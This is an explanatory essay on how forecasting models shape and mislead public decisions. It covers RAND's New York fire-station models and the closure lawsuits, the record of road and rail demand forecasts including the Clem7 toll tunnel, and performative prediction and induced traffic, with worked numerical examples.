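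Other counts differ. Deborah and Rodrick Wallace, the best-known critics of the closures, say the city cut 35 companies between 1972 and 1975. Wolfe lists 28 companies disbanded and 23 opened between 1965 and 1977. Some companies closed only on paper. In 1972, for example, the department disbanded a Bronx ladder company and formed a new one at the same address.

Residents and firefighters sued. The first case, *Maye v. Lindsay* (1972), came before a federal judge on 21 November 1972, the day before the closures were due. The plan would cut the number of engines in Harlem, the South Bronx and Bedford-Stuyvesant, the three poor areas at the centre of the case, from 72 to 67. Judge Stewart refused to stop it. The plaintiffs had little data on what the closures would do, and the fire commissioner had sworn that a delay would "wreak havoc". But Stewart also found that the plaintiffs had raised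 a substantial question about discrimination. In his opinion, which does not mention RAND, he acknowledged that nobody had yet shown whether the plan would work.

RAND's work mattered much more in *Towns v. Beame*, two years later. The city planned to close eight companies, and the plaintiffs' witnesses said that at least 90% of residents in seven of the eight areas belonged to minority groups. Cannella doubted this but accepted it for the sake of argument, so the city had to show that it had chosen the companies on racially neutral grounds. It offered RAND's reports, O'Hagan's affidavit and the testimony of Homer Bishop, a fire chief. Cannella concluded that the choice rested solely on "neutral, non-racial, scientific and empirical data". He called the locations of the closures fortuitous.

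Cannella did not decide whether the models were any good. He said that the wisdom of the cuts was not the court's business. He also had little time to consider it, since he heard evidence over two days and ruled on the second, with the closures due at nine the next morning. He described RAND's reports as independently prepared, but RAND was the city's contractor, Bishop was a co-author of the project's 1975 paper, and, according to the affidavit Cannella quoted, the fire department had helped develop the model. The pattern of closures was not simply chance, because looking for places with fast responses tends to lead to areas with many fire companies, and New York had put many of its companies where there were many fires.

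Green and Kolesar write that the strong analysis behind the closures "was a factor in defeating these lawsuits". In these two cases, the city defeated only a request for an emergency order. Wolfe reports that both cases then became inactive and ended when the plaintiffs agreed to drop them. There was no trial at which the plaintiffs' experts could have challenged the models in detail.

### Did the closures feed the fires?

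Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, an extract from their 1998 book, argue that the cuts RAND recommended set off an epidemic of building fires. They describe fire and abandonment as contagious processes that spread through poor neighbourhoods. Before the cuts, in 1968, the firefighters' unions had forced the city to open 16 extra companies in these areas. Charles Kirby, the division chief in the South Bronx, wrote in 1970 that the new companies would help absorb much of the expected rise in fires.

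They also complained, in a passage Thomson quotes, that RAND had validated its simpler models only against its own simulation. That is unfair to the square root law, since Kolesar and Blum also used real measurements. But those were measurements of travel, so they could not show how a closure would affect deaths or damage.

The modellers replied in a journal article, *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models* (Chaiken, Ignall and colleagues, 1980). They complained that the Wallaces had been repeating the same allegations for more than three years, and that the paper the Wallaces were supposedly criticising barely mentioned New York. Both points may be fair, but neither bears on whether the closures did harm. Wolfe, citing the journal, makes the more useful point that the Wallaces' work projected 340 fire deaths in 1976, while 289 people died.

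Joe Flood brought the charge to a wider audience in *The Fires* (2010). Halbur (2010), in *Pencil Pushers the Culprit in New York Fires*, summarises Flood's claim as being that RAND's money-saving cuts led to deadly fires in the city's poorest neighbourhoods. Flood put much of the blame on O'Hagan and accused him of using the models to please politicians and punish his enemies. Flood quoted an aide who said O'Hagan would make analysts rerun a model if he disliked the result.

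Wolfe, who is evidently O'Hagan's daughter, replies in a page-by-page rebuttal of the book that people normally run a simulation many times with different settings. Both accounts could be true. A chief might order more runs either to test a result or to get one he prefers, and an outsider could tell which only from a record of every run and the reason for it.

Wolfe has an obvious interest in the dispute, but she takes many of her figures from the department's annual reports. The Bronx gained ten companies and lost five between 1965 and 1977. Flood had emphasised the loss of 12 backup companies in poor areas. Wolfe finds that the city closed seven of them and moved or reorganised the other five, nearly all within three-quarters of a mile. Fire deaths peaked at 310 in 1970, when the department had its most firefighters. In 1975, when it had almost 3,000 fewer firefighters, 245 people died.

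The number of building fires is harder to interpret. The Bronx had 10,937 in 1969, 13,996 in 1976 and 10,054 in 1978, although the department changed its categories in 1977. The quick fall is some evidence against the closures being the main cause, but an epidemic of fires like the one the Wallaces describe would also fade as fewer buildings were left to burn. Borough totals therefore cannot show whether the closures were the main cause. A better test would compare neighbourhoods that lost companies with similar ones that kept them.

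### The landlords' insurance

Bench Ansfield's history *Born in Flames* (2025) blames the fires on landlords who burned their own buildings for the insurance money. After the riots of the 1960s, many insurers declared Black neighbourhoods uninsurable. In 1968 Congress authorised Fair Access to Insurance Requirements (FAIR) plans, which covered owners whom private insurers had turned away. The payouts could far exceed what a building was worth. *The Burning of the Bronx*, a review of the book in Metropolitics, describes how Carmine Lanni bought a Bronx apartment building for $5,000 and insured it for about 50 times as much. In 1976 he hired a handyman to set fire to it while 17 families lived there, but the handyman botched the job.

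According to The New Republic's *Who Burned the Bronx?*, Ansfield calls the evidence against landlords "unequivocal". Some of the best evidence is that the arson wave hardly touched public housing, or the thousands of homes the city took over in the late 1970s from landlords who owed taxes. If the closures had been the main cause, these homes should have burned too. Public housing is an imperfect comparison, because a modern tower may resist fire better than an old tenement. The homes taken over from private landlords are a better comparison, although the city acquired them around the time fires were falling anyway.

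The share of the fires that were arson is uncertain. Ansfield counts 13,752 verified cases in New York buildings in 1976, which would be 24% of the 56,810 building fires in the department's annual report. Flood put the late-1970s share below 7%, while a fire chief at the time estimated 25% to 40%. Fire marshals did not investigate every suspicious fire, and the city had cut the number of marshals to 35 during the 1975 budget crisis. That cut may have mattered more to an arsonist than the closure of a nearby firehouse.

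*The Bronx Is Burning*, a 2025 working paper by Ellen, Hartley and colleagues from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, tested the insurance explanation in 26 cities. The researchers used old city directories to find neighbourhoods where access to private insurers had fallen between 1940 and 1967, since owners there were most likely to need a FAIR plan. They measured how the gap between these neighbourhoods and others in the same city changed after 1968, then compared that change between states that adopted FAIR plans early and states that did not. In the early FAIR states, the neighbourhoods lost about 313 extra pre-war homes per census tract, or 30% of the 1950 average. General decline alone should have hurt such neighbourhoods about equally in both groups of states. The same test with law firms in place of insurers showed no such effect.

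About a third of the loss had appeared by 1970, before New York's first round of closures. The result also holds when the researchers leave out any one city, so it does not depend on New York or its Fire Project.

Their evidence on fires is weaker. Cities in early FAIR states had 32% more building fires after 1968 than a comparison with other cities predicts, which implies about 13,000 extra fires in New York in 1978. But the researchers had no records of which buildings had FAIR policies, and other changes in those states could explain part of the difference. A government inquiry in 1978 found no conclusive evidence that FAIR plans encouraged arson.

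Insurance is the better-supported explanation for most of the destruction, because it fits the timing, the kinds of building that burned and the losses in other cities. But the closures may also have contributed. Ellen and colleagues did not measure fire protection, and even a fire that a landlord starts will do more damage if the engine arrives late.

### What is still wrong with the models

If the closures were not the main cause of the fires, Flood greatly exaggerates in his subtitle by claiming that a computer formula helped to burn down New York City. Nor can anyone measure the harm by attributing every fire after 1972 to RAND. But several criticisms of the models do not depend on who lit the fires.

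When the closures began, the department assumed that response time affected losses, but nobody had measured the link. The 1977 study came after most of the closures and used fires from before them, so it could not have guided those decisions or shown their effects. The siting model used static response times, so it would understate the effect of a closure on a busy night, whatever caused the fires. Arson makes this problem worse because an arson wave keeps more companies out at once. It can also move fires to new streets, while the siting model relied on alarms from earlier years. The ruling in *Towns v. Beame* is also weak evidence for the models, because the judge never examined how well they worked.

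The police had a similar problem with another RAND model, which allocated patrol cars. It did not directly represent calls that needed more than one car, which made up over 30% of calls in New York. A simple adjustment could make up for this while there were plenty of cars. After the city cut the force in the late 1970s, the police found that real delays were significantly longer than the model predicted. They asked Kolesar for a revision, and his colleague Linda Green built a version that included calls needing several cars. The police could find the error because the model predicted delays, which they could compare with real ones. The fire models predicted travel times, so a similar check could have confirmed every prediction without showing whether more people died.

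## Why have traffic and ridership forecasts so often been wrong?

Road and rail forecasts are much easier to check than New York's fire models were. Nobody could count the deaths that a closure caused, but researchers can count vehicles or passengers once a road or railway opens, and they have done so for well over a thousand projects. New railways and toll roads usually attract far fewer people than forecasters predicted. Forecasts for free roads are roughly right on average, but many are badly wrong.

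Forecasts that are too high or too low both cost money. Flyvbjerg, Skamris Holm and Buhl report in *How (In)accurate Are Demand Forecasts in Public Works Projects?* (2013, first published in 2005) that the passenger forecast for Bangkok's $2 billion Skytrain was 2.5 times the actual figure, so the city has platforms too long for its trains. British auditors found roads where forecasters had expected too little traffic, and widening a busy road costs much more than building the extra lane at the start.

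### The four-step model

The standard tool for these forecasts is the four-step model. It starts from someone else's forecasts of population, jobs and land use, then works through four calculations:

1. Trip generation estimates how many trips begin and end in each zone.
2. Distribution links the beginnings to the ends, giving the number of trips between each pair of zones.
3. Choice of mode divides those trips between cars, buses, trains and so on, according to time and cost.
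4. Assignment puts the trips onto particular roads or rail lines.

Each step uses the result of the one before, so errors multiply. Here is an invented forecast for a new rail line, next to what might really happen:

| | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Homes in the area | 10,000 | 9,000 |
| Trips per home per day | 8 | 7.5 |
| Share of trips going to the city centre | 25% | 22% |
| Share of those made by rail | 30% | 25% |
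| Share of rail trips using the new line | 80% | 75% |
| Passengers per day on the new line | 4,800 | 2,784 |

None of the inputs is off by more than 17%, but ridership is 42% below the forecast. If some of the errors had gone the other way, they would have partly cancelled out. An overseer who checks the inputs one at a time might find each one reasonable and not notice that they are all wrong in the same direction.

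The model also leaves things out, and Harvey (2019) lists several such weaknesses in *Traffic forecasting performance of PPP and toll roads*, a review for the Australian government's transport research bureau. The basic version keeps the total number of trips fixed even if congestion or fuel prices would lead people to stay at home. Many modellers simulate only the busiest hours and multiply the result by an "expansion factor" to get a daily total. For example, 5,000 vehicles in the peak hour become 60,000 a day with a factor of 12, but only 45,000 with a factor of 9. The choice of factor matters a great deal for a toll road, because drivers have less reason to pay at eleven in the morning, when the free route is clear.

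Toll forecasts also depend on what drivers would pay to save time. Modellers often use a single value for everyone making the same kind of trip. Suppose a tunnel saves ten minutes and costs $4, and five drivers value their time at $10, $12, $15, $18 and $95 an hour. The average is $30 an hour, which makes ten minutes worth $5, so a model using the average would predict that all five will pay. But the toll works out to $24 per hour saved, and only one of the five drivers values time that highly.

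### What the counts showed

In 1989 Don Pickrell, an economist at the US Department of Transportation, published an influential comparison of forecast and actual ridership on new American rail lines. Flyvbjerg and his co-authors later gathered a much larger sample of 210 projects in 14 countries, completed between 1969 and 1998. They compared the forecast that decision-makers had when they approved each project with traffic in the first year.

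Harvey summarises Robert Bain's study of toll roads, bridges and tunnels around the world, and David Hensher and Zheng Li's study of toll roads in Australia. The largest study of ordinary roads, NCHRP Report 934 (National Academies, 2020), used projects from six US states and four European countries.

| Study | Projects | Actual use compared with forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Pickrell | 9 US rail projects | 28% to 85% lower |
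| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 25 rail projects | 51% lower on average |
| Flyvbjerg and colleagues | 183 road projects | 9.5% higher on average; half were off by more than 20% |
| Bain | 104 toll roads, bridges and tunnels | 23% lower on average, with a standard deviation of 26 points |
| Hensher and Li | 14 Australian toll roads | 45% lower on average |
| National Academies | About 1,300 road projects | About 6% lower on average; 90% were between 38% lower and 37% higher |

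The rail average excludes two German lines that attracted far more passengers than forecast. Including them reduces the average shortfall to 40%. Flyvbjerg and colleagues also describe their main rail result as an average overestimate of 106%, which sounds twice as bad but is the same finding. If 4,860 people use a line forecast to carry 10,000, ridership is 51% below the forecast, so the forecast is 106% above ridership.

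First-year comparisons can overstate forecasting errors because people take time to change their habits. This explains some of the shortfall on toll roads but not most of it. Traffic on the roads Bain studied was 23% below forecast in the first year and still 20% below in the fifth. Errors on the Australian roads shrank over time, but traffic on some of them was still 19% below forecast after six years.

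Rail forecasts may have improved since Flyvbjerg's study, in which 84% of the rail projects had ridership more than 20% below forecast. A review of 19 newer projects by the US Federal Transit Administration, presented in 2004, found that 68% did. That is still a poor record, and with so few projects the difference could be due to chance.

### Why the studies disagree

The studies measured different kinds of project. Many in the National Academies study were routine jobs such as resurfacing, where the forecaster can start from last year's traffic. A new toll tunnel has no traffic history, and drivers can take a free route instead. The researchers also had to use whatever records were available. One agency had kept nearly all its forecasts since the early 2000s and supplied 44% of the projects, while others had mostly kept records of their biggest projects. So the 6% average is not a fair guide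 to how a large new road will turn out.

An average error can also be small because large errors cancel out. If one road carries 40% more traffic than forecast and another carries 40% less, the average error is zero even though both forecasts were bad. The typical error in the National Academies study was 17%, ignoring direction.

Forecast errors also depend on the period. From the 1970s to the 1990s, car ownership grew and more women took paid jobs, so traffic tended to exceed the forecasts. Many of the projects in the National Academies study opened around the recession that began in 2008. The researchers estimate that each extra percentage point of unemployment in the opening year cuts traffic by about 3%, so a road that opened with unemployment at 9.5% instead of 4.5% would carry about 15% less traffic. After they adjusted for the recession, average traffic in the sample was about 1%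 above forecast.

Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no improvement in accuracy over 30 years, but the National Academies study found that newer forecasts were more accurate. Its researchers point out, however, that forecasting may have become easier, since states now build fewer big projects and their recent records include more small ones.

How much an error matters depends on the decision. According to the National Academies study, 95% of the forecasts were accurate to within half a lane, so a perfect forecast would rarely have changed the number of lanes. A toll company has much less room for error. If it has borrowed against a forecast of 100,000 vehicles a day and gets 80,000, it may be unable to pay its lenders.

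### Honest mistakes

The simplest explanation is that the future is hard to predict. The National Academies researchers reworked several forecasts using the actual figures for jobs, population, fuel prices and other inputs. On the Cynthiana Bypass in Kentucky, traffic was about 30% below forecast on three of the four sections, mainly because the forecasters had expected too many vehicles from outside the area. Correcting that one assumption brought the error below 4% on three sections.

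The Indian Street Bridge in Florida is a more worrying case for anyone who has to check a model. Traffic was 60% below forecast, and correcting the known input errors only reduced the gap to 56%. The researchers could not explain the remaining gap. The model had matched traffic in its base year reasonably well, so the usual test had not revealed a problem.

Careful calibration can make a forecast worse, as it did in Denmark. Traffic fell there after the oil crises of 1973 and 1979, and forecasters adjusted their models to fit, assuming the change would last. But traffic grew strongly again in the 1980s, and the average error in Danish road forecasts rose from 3% to 55% in about a decade.

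Honest error explains the forecasts for free roads well, because some are too high and others too low. It is a poor explanation for rail, because more than nine in ten of the rail forecasts in Flyvbjerg's main sample were too high, and random mistakes should not be so one-sided. Forecasters may be optimistic about projects they work on, and all six projects that the National Academies researchers examined closely had less traffic than forecast. But some scholars think the rail forecasts were too high because somebody wanted high numbers.

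### The case that promoters lie

The planning professor Martin Wachs argued in the 1980s that planners sometimes lie with numbers. He wrote that the most effective planner may be one who can "cloak advocacy in the guise of scientific or technical rationality". In his 1990 article *Deception in Dallas*, the economist John Kain accused the city's transit authority of using misleading land-use and ridership forecasts to promote a rail system.

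Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that because cities compete for national money to build railways, a promoter with an honest forecast may lose to one with an inflated forecast. Competition for road money is usually weaker, and road forecasts are less biased. The researchers also collected explanations for the forecast errors on 234 projects from project managers and other researchers. For rail, "deliberately slanted forecasts" was the second most common explanation. For roads, the main explanations were technical, such as out-of-date trip data and development that did not follow land-use plans.

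People close to these projects blamed slanted forecasts strikingly often. But the study could not fully separate managers' accounts from researchers' accounts, and a researcher who already believes that promoters lie may call a forecast slanted when a manager would call it mistaken.

Promoters can inflate a forecast in many ways. Harvey cites Bain's list of 21 for toll roads, including overstating what drivers will pay and relying on speculative development. Many of these don't require a false statement. A forecaster can pick the top of a reasonable range for each input and defend each choice separately.

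### How unbiased forecasts can still disappoint

Eliasson and Fosgerau (2013), in *Cost overruns and demand shortfalls*, showed that the one-sided pattern can arise even if nobody lied. Governments tend to build the schemes with the best forecasts, and a forecast is more likely to be among the best if it is too high. Schemes whose forecasts happen to be too low tend not to be built, so nobody finds out that they would have done better than expected.

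Suppose a government is choosing between ten rail schemes, each of which would really attract 20,000 passengers a day. The forecasts are unbiased, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 4,000. The highest of ten such forecasts is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations too high:

20,000 + 1.54 × 4,000 ≈ 26,200

The government builds that scheme, and 20,000 people use it. Ridership is about 24% below the forecast although nobody lied and the ten forecasts had no bias between them. The shortfall grows with the number of schemes competing:

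| Schemes competing | Average of the highest forecast | Shortfall after opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20,000 | 0% |
| 2 | 22,300 | 10% |
| 10 | 26,200 | 24% |
| 100 | 30,000 | 33% |

Economists call this effect the winner's curse. In an auction, the bidder who most overestimates what an item is worth tends to win it and pay too much. Bids for toll roads work similarly, since a company that expects more traffic can offer the government better terms.

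Eliasson and Fosgerau tested this idea on 461 road and rail schemes that Sweden had shortlisted for its 2010–2021 transport plan. They treated the official costs and benefits as true, added random errors to create forecasts, and selected the 100 schemes that then looked like the best value. These schemes were much worse value than forecast, but still much better than a random selection would have been, so the forecasts were worth using. Because the researchers invented the errors, the exercise shows how large the effect could be but not how much of any real shortfall it explains.

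Selection probably explains a good part of the 51% shortfall on railways, and it could explain most of it if promoters screen schemes severely at an early stage. For selection to explain all of it in the ten-scheme example, the standard deviation of the forecast errors would have to be about 69% of true demand, which seems too high. With a hundred schemes, 42% would be enough. This is more plausible, since actual traffic on Flyvbjerg's roads varied around the forecasts with a standard deviation of 44%, and a promoter may drop many ideas before the public hears of any.

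The contrast between rail and free roads is not enough to tell lying from selection, because both inflate forecasts wherever a high forecast helps a scheme win approval. Eliasson and Fosgerau accept that there is substantial evidence of deliberate deception, but they object to inferring it from the averages. Better evidence would come from inside a project, such as earlier forecasts for the same scheme or messages about who chose the assumptions, and both exist for one failed tunnel in Australia.

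### What Clem7's investors were told

The Clem7, a toll tunnel in Brisbane, opened in March 2010. The group that won the contract to build and run it included the construction firm Leighton and the bank ABN Amro. While preparing its bid, the group hired the consultancy Maunsell, later renamed AECOM, to forecast the traffic. The group then raised about A$700 million from shareholders and A$1.4 billion from banks.

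AECOM's full report contained two traffic forecasts, a "base" case for shareholders and a more cautious "bank" case for lenders. The June 2006 document inviting the public to buy shares included AECOM's summary of only the base case, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 8)* (2016). Shareholders therefore didn't see the lower forecast, which would have shown them a range. The base case predicted about 100,000 vehicles a day 18 months after opening, as The Construction Index's *Aecom sued* (2012) reports.

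A year after opening, the tunnel was carrying about 26,000 vehicles a day, compared with the 95,000 forecast for that month. Tolls were lower than the forecast had assumed, which should have attracted more drivers. The tunnel company had already collapsed in February 2011. Shareholders, lenders and the company's receivers all sued AECOM, and the shareholders' case made internal emails public.

In July 2006, shortly after the share offer was published, an AECOM forecaster named Denis Johnston wrote in an email that the forecast had perhaps 20 key assumptions. He had seen each one "pushed to the most favourable position for the revenue", though still within a plausible range. He thought it possible but unlikely that they would all turn out that way. The most important assumptions were the population and job forecasts, which AECOM had not made itself. The email appears in *Hopkins v AECOM Australia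 Pty Ltd (No 7)* (2016), another ruling in the case.

Another AECOM forecaster, Alan Broadbent, had asked colleagues in November 2005 to tell Leighton's Peter Hicks that the low case was the most realistic. Bacon's *Tunnels And Toll-Roads*, an article critical of the companies, reports that Broadbent objected when he later noticed that the low case had disappeared from a presentation to investors, and that a banker replied that describing it would "only serve to confuse the investors". The banker reasoned that shareholders needed to see the base case because their promised return depended on it, but that was also the best reason to tell them how likely the base case was.

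The group bidding for the tunnel paid for the forecast. According to *Hopkins v AECOM Australia Pty Ltd (No 5)* (2015), the shareholders alleged that up to A$1 million of AECOM's A$2.5 million fee depended on the group winning. They also alleged that AECOM had earlier given Brisbane City Council forecasts about 50% lower, based on a model of the whole day instead of the morning peak. They alleged that the share document mentioned neither the fee arrangement nor the earlier forecasts. AECOM's figure for the tunnel's environmental statement was 57,000 vehicles a day, according to the blog Road Pricing (2012).

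The shareholders' case was settled before trial for A$121 million, so no court ruled on any of this. Local Transport Today's *AECOM offers settlement to investors in Oz toll road flop* (2016) reports that nobody admitted liability. AECOM denied believing that the low case was the most realistic, and said that the manager who approved the summary thought the base case was the right one to publish. TransportXtra's *Should consultants get sued for errors in traffic forecasts* quotes the company as saying it was "neither legally nor ethically responsible" for investors' losses.

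The emails are good evidence that the bidders wanted favourable assumptions and that some of the forecasters were uneasy about it. They are weaker evidence of lying, since Johnston himself described the assumptions as plausible. Selection may also have played a part, because a bidder with a lower forecast would have found it harder to win.

A different forecaster, the engineering firm Arup, also overestimated traffic on Brisbane's next big toll tunnel, Airport Link. Arup projected 135,000 vehicles a day, but only 53,000 came, according to Global Construction Review's *Arup faces possible class action lawsuit*. Arup also settled out of court.

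Pressure from the bidders cannot fully explain Clem7's failure, because even the environmental statement's forecast of 57,000 was more than twice the actual traffic of 26,000. Shareholders who had seen both that forecast and the later one of 100,000 would have known that the later one was shaky, but they would probably still have expected traffic somewhere between the two.

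## How can a forecast change the city it describes?

A traffic count is a fair test of a forecast only if the forecast did not affect the traffic. Planners use forecasts to decide how many lanes, homes or police patrols to provide, and people respond to what they get. Through this effect, called performativity, a forecast can come true because planners acted on it or fail because drivers acted on it.

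### The formula that traders carried

The idea comes largely from sociologists who study markets. In 1998 Michel Callon argued that economic theories help to create the markets they describe. Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo supplied the standard example in 2003, according to *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026), with a study of the Chicago options exchange. Options are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price by a certain date, and the Black–Scholes–Merton formula, published in 1973, calculates what they should cost. The exchange opened the same year, and at first its prices often differed a good deal from the formula's. Traders then began to carry printed sheets of the formula's prices. They bought options priced below those on the sheet and sold options priced above them, which pushed market prices towards the formula's.

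MacKenzie later distinguished several degrees of performativity. It is "generic" if a council merely runs a traffic model, and "effective" if using the model changes what happens. In the strongest form, which he called "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the model makes the world more like the model.

Using a model can also make the world less like it, an effect MacKenzie and Bamford call counterperformativity. The share crash of October 1987 may be an example. Many large investors were following a strategy, derived from option theory, that involved selling shares as prices fell. The theory assumed that prices move smoothly, but so many investors sold at once that prices dropped in jumps. Afterwards, option prices departed from the theory's formula in a way they had not before.

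MacKenzie thought that backing from important people could make only some formulas come true. Traders who relied on a bad one would have lost money and dropped it. Road forecasts have a similar limit. The owners of the Clem7 tunnel built it for far more traffic than they got.

### A road built to its own forecast

Suppose a council builds as many lanes as the traffic forecast calls for, and extra lanes attract drivers, so the traffic on a road will equal 40,000 vehicles a day plus half the forecast. The modeller starts with a forecast of 50,000. After each count she retrains the model, which means adjusting it to fit the new data, and the council widens the road to match the new forecast.

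| Round | Forecast | Traffic | Forecast too low by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 15,000 |
| 2 | 65,000 | 72,500 | 7,500 |
| 3 | 72,500 | 76,250 | 3,750 |
| 4 | 76,250 | 78,125 | 1,875 |
| Eventually | 80,000 | 80,000 | 0 |

The error halves each time and the forecast settles at 80,000, where it is exactly right. In a second hypothetical town, 80,000 people will drive no matter what the council builds, so a forecast of 80,000 is exactly right there too. An auditor who compares forecasts with counts would rate both models as perfectly accurate, although half the traffic in the first town is there only because of the forecast. If the first council had built for 60,000 vehicles, it would have got 70,000.

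Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, gave this problem a general mathematical form. In ordinary machine learning, a developer looks for the model that makes the smallest errors on a fixed body of data. Here the data depend on which model people are using. If θ stands for the model's settings and D(θ) for the data that arise once people act on that model, the quantity to minimise is the performative risk:

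PR(θ) = average of loss(Z; θ), where Z comes from D(θ)

The loss is a penalty for prediction errors, such as the squared error. The settings θ appear twice because changing them alters both the predictions and the outcomes used to check those predictions.

Perdomo and colleagues then proved that retraining settles down when ε < γ/β. ε measures how far the data can move when the model changes by a given amount. γ is the least that the penalty curves upwards around the best-fitting model, and β is the most that the penalty's slope can change as the model or the data change. For squared errors on a single number, γ and β are equal, so the condition becomes ε < 1. In the road example ε is 0.5, which is also why the error halves every round. If each extra vehicle in the forecast brought 1.2 real ones, every retraining would raise the forecast further, until the city ran out of land, money or drivers.

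### The best-scoring forecast can exaggerate

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk of the available models. In the road example, 80,000 is both. The two can differ when outcomes are uncertain, as in the following example, adapted from Perdomo and colleagues' biased coin.

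Suppose a council publishes the chance that each shop on a struggling high street will close within five years. If the forecast were 50%, then 70% of the shops would close. Because lenders read the forecasts, each percentage point above 50 would add 0.2 points to the closure rate.

A forecast of 75% is stable because it raises the closure rate from 70% to 75%, which matches the forecast. Its average squared error is 0.188. A forecast of 83% has a slightly lower error, 0.183, even though only about 77% of the shops close. The exaggerated forecast causes more shops to close, and outcomes that mostly go one way are easier to predict. A developer who searched for the lowest error would therefore choose a forecast that is less honest and worse for the shopkeepers.

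Perdomo and colleagues show that under certain conditions the stable and optimal models are close together, and that they get closer as people react less to the predictions. But performative risk counts only prediction errors, so it leaves out effects such as a shop closing. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) adds that the original framework cannot compare using a system with not using one, which is often the comparison a council most needs.

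Later work suggests that accuracy is even less reassuring. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a model can shape outcomes and still make predictions that no efficient test from a chosen family could distinguish from the truth. It also discusses whether such predictions are worth having. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues examined what happens when a developer learns from one group and applies the model to a larger one. In the worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For example, a parking app might look accurate among its existing users, who go where it sends them, but fail once the whole city has it. Rodemann and colleagues also found that the more a model changes the world, the less its developer can learn about the world from the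 resulting data.

*Statistical Inference under Performativity* (November 2026) develops ways to draw valid statistical conclusions when the model affects the data. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* objects to searching for a stable point and recommends continuous involvement by institutions instead. The objection has some force in the road example, where the stable point is only the road size at which traffic matches the council's forecast.

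### Predict and provide

British road planners spent decades forecasting traffic growth and building enough road to carry it, a policy that critics called "predict and provide". The evidence that roads create traffic was older than the policy. In *Impact of Induced Demand on Benefits*, a review for the Department for Transport, Goodwin (2026) quotes a 1938 government study of London's Great West Road. As soon as it opened in 1925, the new road carried four and a half times as many vehicles as the old route, yet traffic on the old route did not fall. In 1968 the Ministry of Transport reported that large schemes often attracted 5% to 25% more traffic than the normal forecast.

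In the late 1970s the ministry decided to assume that extra road capacity did not materially affect the volume of traffic, except in a few special cases such as new estuary crossings. Goodwin has found no published evidence for that decision. Objectors had little chance of contesting it, since the House of Lords ruled in 1980 that they could not challenge national traffic forecasts at a road inquiry, in effect because the forecasts were government policy. The ruling no longer applies in practice, but for years an inspector could consider a road without hearing arguments about whether it was needed to carry the forecast traffic.

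A modeller who leaves out induced traffic overstates the benefit of a road in two ways. They overestimate how bad congestion will be without the road, because some people would travel less as queues worsened, and they overestimate how fast traffic will flow once the road opens. Even a little extra traffic can greatly reduce the time saved. Suppose 10,000 drivers a day each take 30 minutes over a trip, and widening the road would cut this to 20. With no extra traffic, the drivers save a total of 100,000 minutes a day. If 1,000 more drivers arrive and the trip takes 23 minutes, the original drivers save 70,000.

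The newcomers benefit too, but by less. Some would have travelled for almost any improvement, while others only just found the trip worthwhile, so economists credit them with half the time saving on average, or 3.5 minutes each and 3,500 minutes in total. This brings the total benefit to 73,500 minutes, which means that 10% more traffic has reduced it by about 27%. If the road costs the equivalent of 60,000 minutes a day, its net benefit falls by about two-thirds, from 40,000 minutes to 13,500.

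In 1994 the government's Standing Advisory Committee on Trunk Road Assessment (SACTRA), of which Goodwin was a member, concluded that induced traffic exists and that appraisals should allow for it. The transport secretary, Brian Mawhinney, accepted in a written answer in Hansard (1994) that traffic might in some cases rise by more than the usual methods allowed. He promised to review the national road schemes still being planned, but maintained that new roads generate few entirely new trips. Even if he was right, new roads can add a lot of traffic by making existing trips longer, as when a driver gives up the local supermarket for one ten miles away.

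### How an audit can miss the extra traffic

Officials at the Department had told SACTRA that if induced traffic existed, roads would carry more traffic than forecast after they opened. Many did, but the officials attributed this to national forecasts that had been too low. After 1989 the national forecasts were too high, so comparing actual traffic with the forecasts began to hide induced traffic.

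Suppose a road due for improvement carries 40,000 vehicles a day. The modeller expects general growth of 25% and no induced traffic, so the forecast is 50,000. General growth turns out to be only 10%, which would have brought traffic to 44,000 without the improvement. The improvement attracts another 5,000 vehicles, so the count is 49,000. An evaluator who compares the count with the forecast sees a shortfall of 1,000 and no sign of induced traffic. The evaluator would find the 5,000 induced vehicles by comparing the count with the 44,000 that the road would have carried without the improvement.

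According to Goodwin, National Highways made the first kind of comparison in its evaluations from about 2002 and reported that most schemes showed no signs of induced traffic. Critics working for the countryside charity CPRE compared improved roads with similar unimproved ones in the same region, and found about as much induced traffic as SACTRA had, or more. Under National Highways' *POPE Methodology Manual* (2024), evaluators now take a similar approach, using regional trends on the same type of road to estimate what traffic would have been without the scheme.

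Goodwin wants National Highways to recalculate its earlier evaluations. He found that at least one of the reports published in February 2026, on a stretch of the M1, used the new method. That report covers a period ending in 2022, so the pandemic makes it a poor guide to induced traffic.

### How much traffic comes with new roads?

The best-known estimate, from *The Fundamental Law of Road Congestion* (Duranton and Turner, 2011), is that driving on interstate highways in American cities rises in proportion to the length of highway, so 10% more highway brings about 10% more driving (an elasticity of 1). The extra driving came from existing residents, businesses that rely heavily on transport, and people moving in. Those newcomers may have reduced traffic in the cities they left, so the national increase could be smaller.

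Reason Foundation's *Examining Claims About Induced Demand, Adding Road Capacity and Traffic Congestion* argues that opponents of road building claim far more than this study proved. That criticism is fair if campaigners apply the result to every road, since Duranton and Turner themselves call their evidence for other major urban roads "suggestive".

Estimates for whole networks are much lower. RAND Europe's *A review of induced travel demand*, a 2018 study with the consultancy WSP, reports an elasticity of around 0.2 for state road networks in the United States and the national network in the Netherlands. Goodwin cites a 2025 study of part of Pakistan that found 0.6.

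The size of the elasticity decides how far a forecast can fulfil itself. Imagine a network that carries 50,000 vehicles a day and would go on doing so if nobody expanded it. A modeller forecasts 80,000, and the government adds 60% more capacity:

| Elasticity | Traffic after the expansion | Would the forecast look right? |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 54,900 | No, traffic is 31% below it |
| 0.6 | 66,300 | No, traffic is 17% below it |
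| 1 | 80,000 | Yes, exactly |

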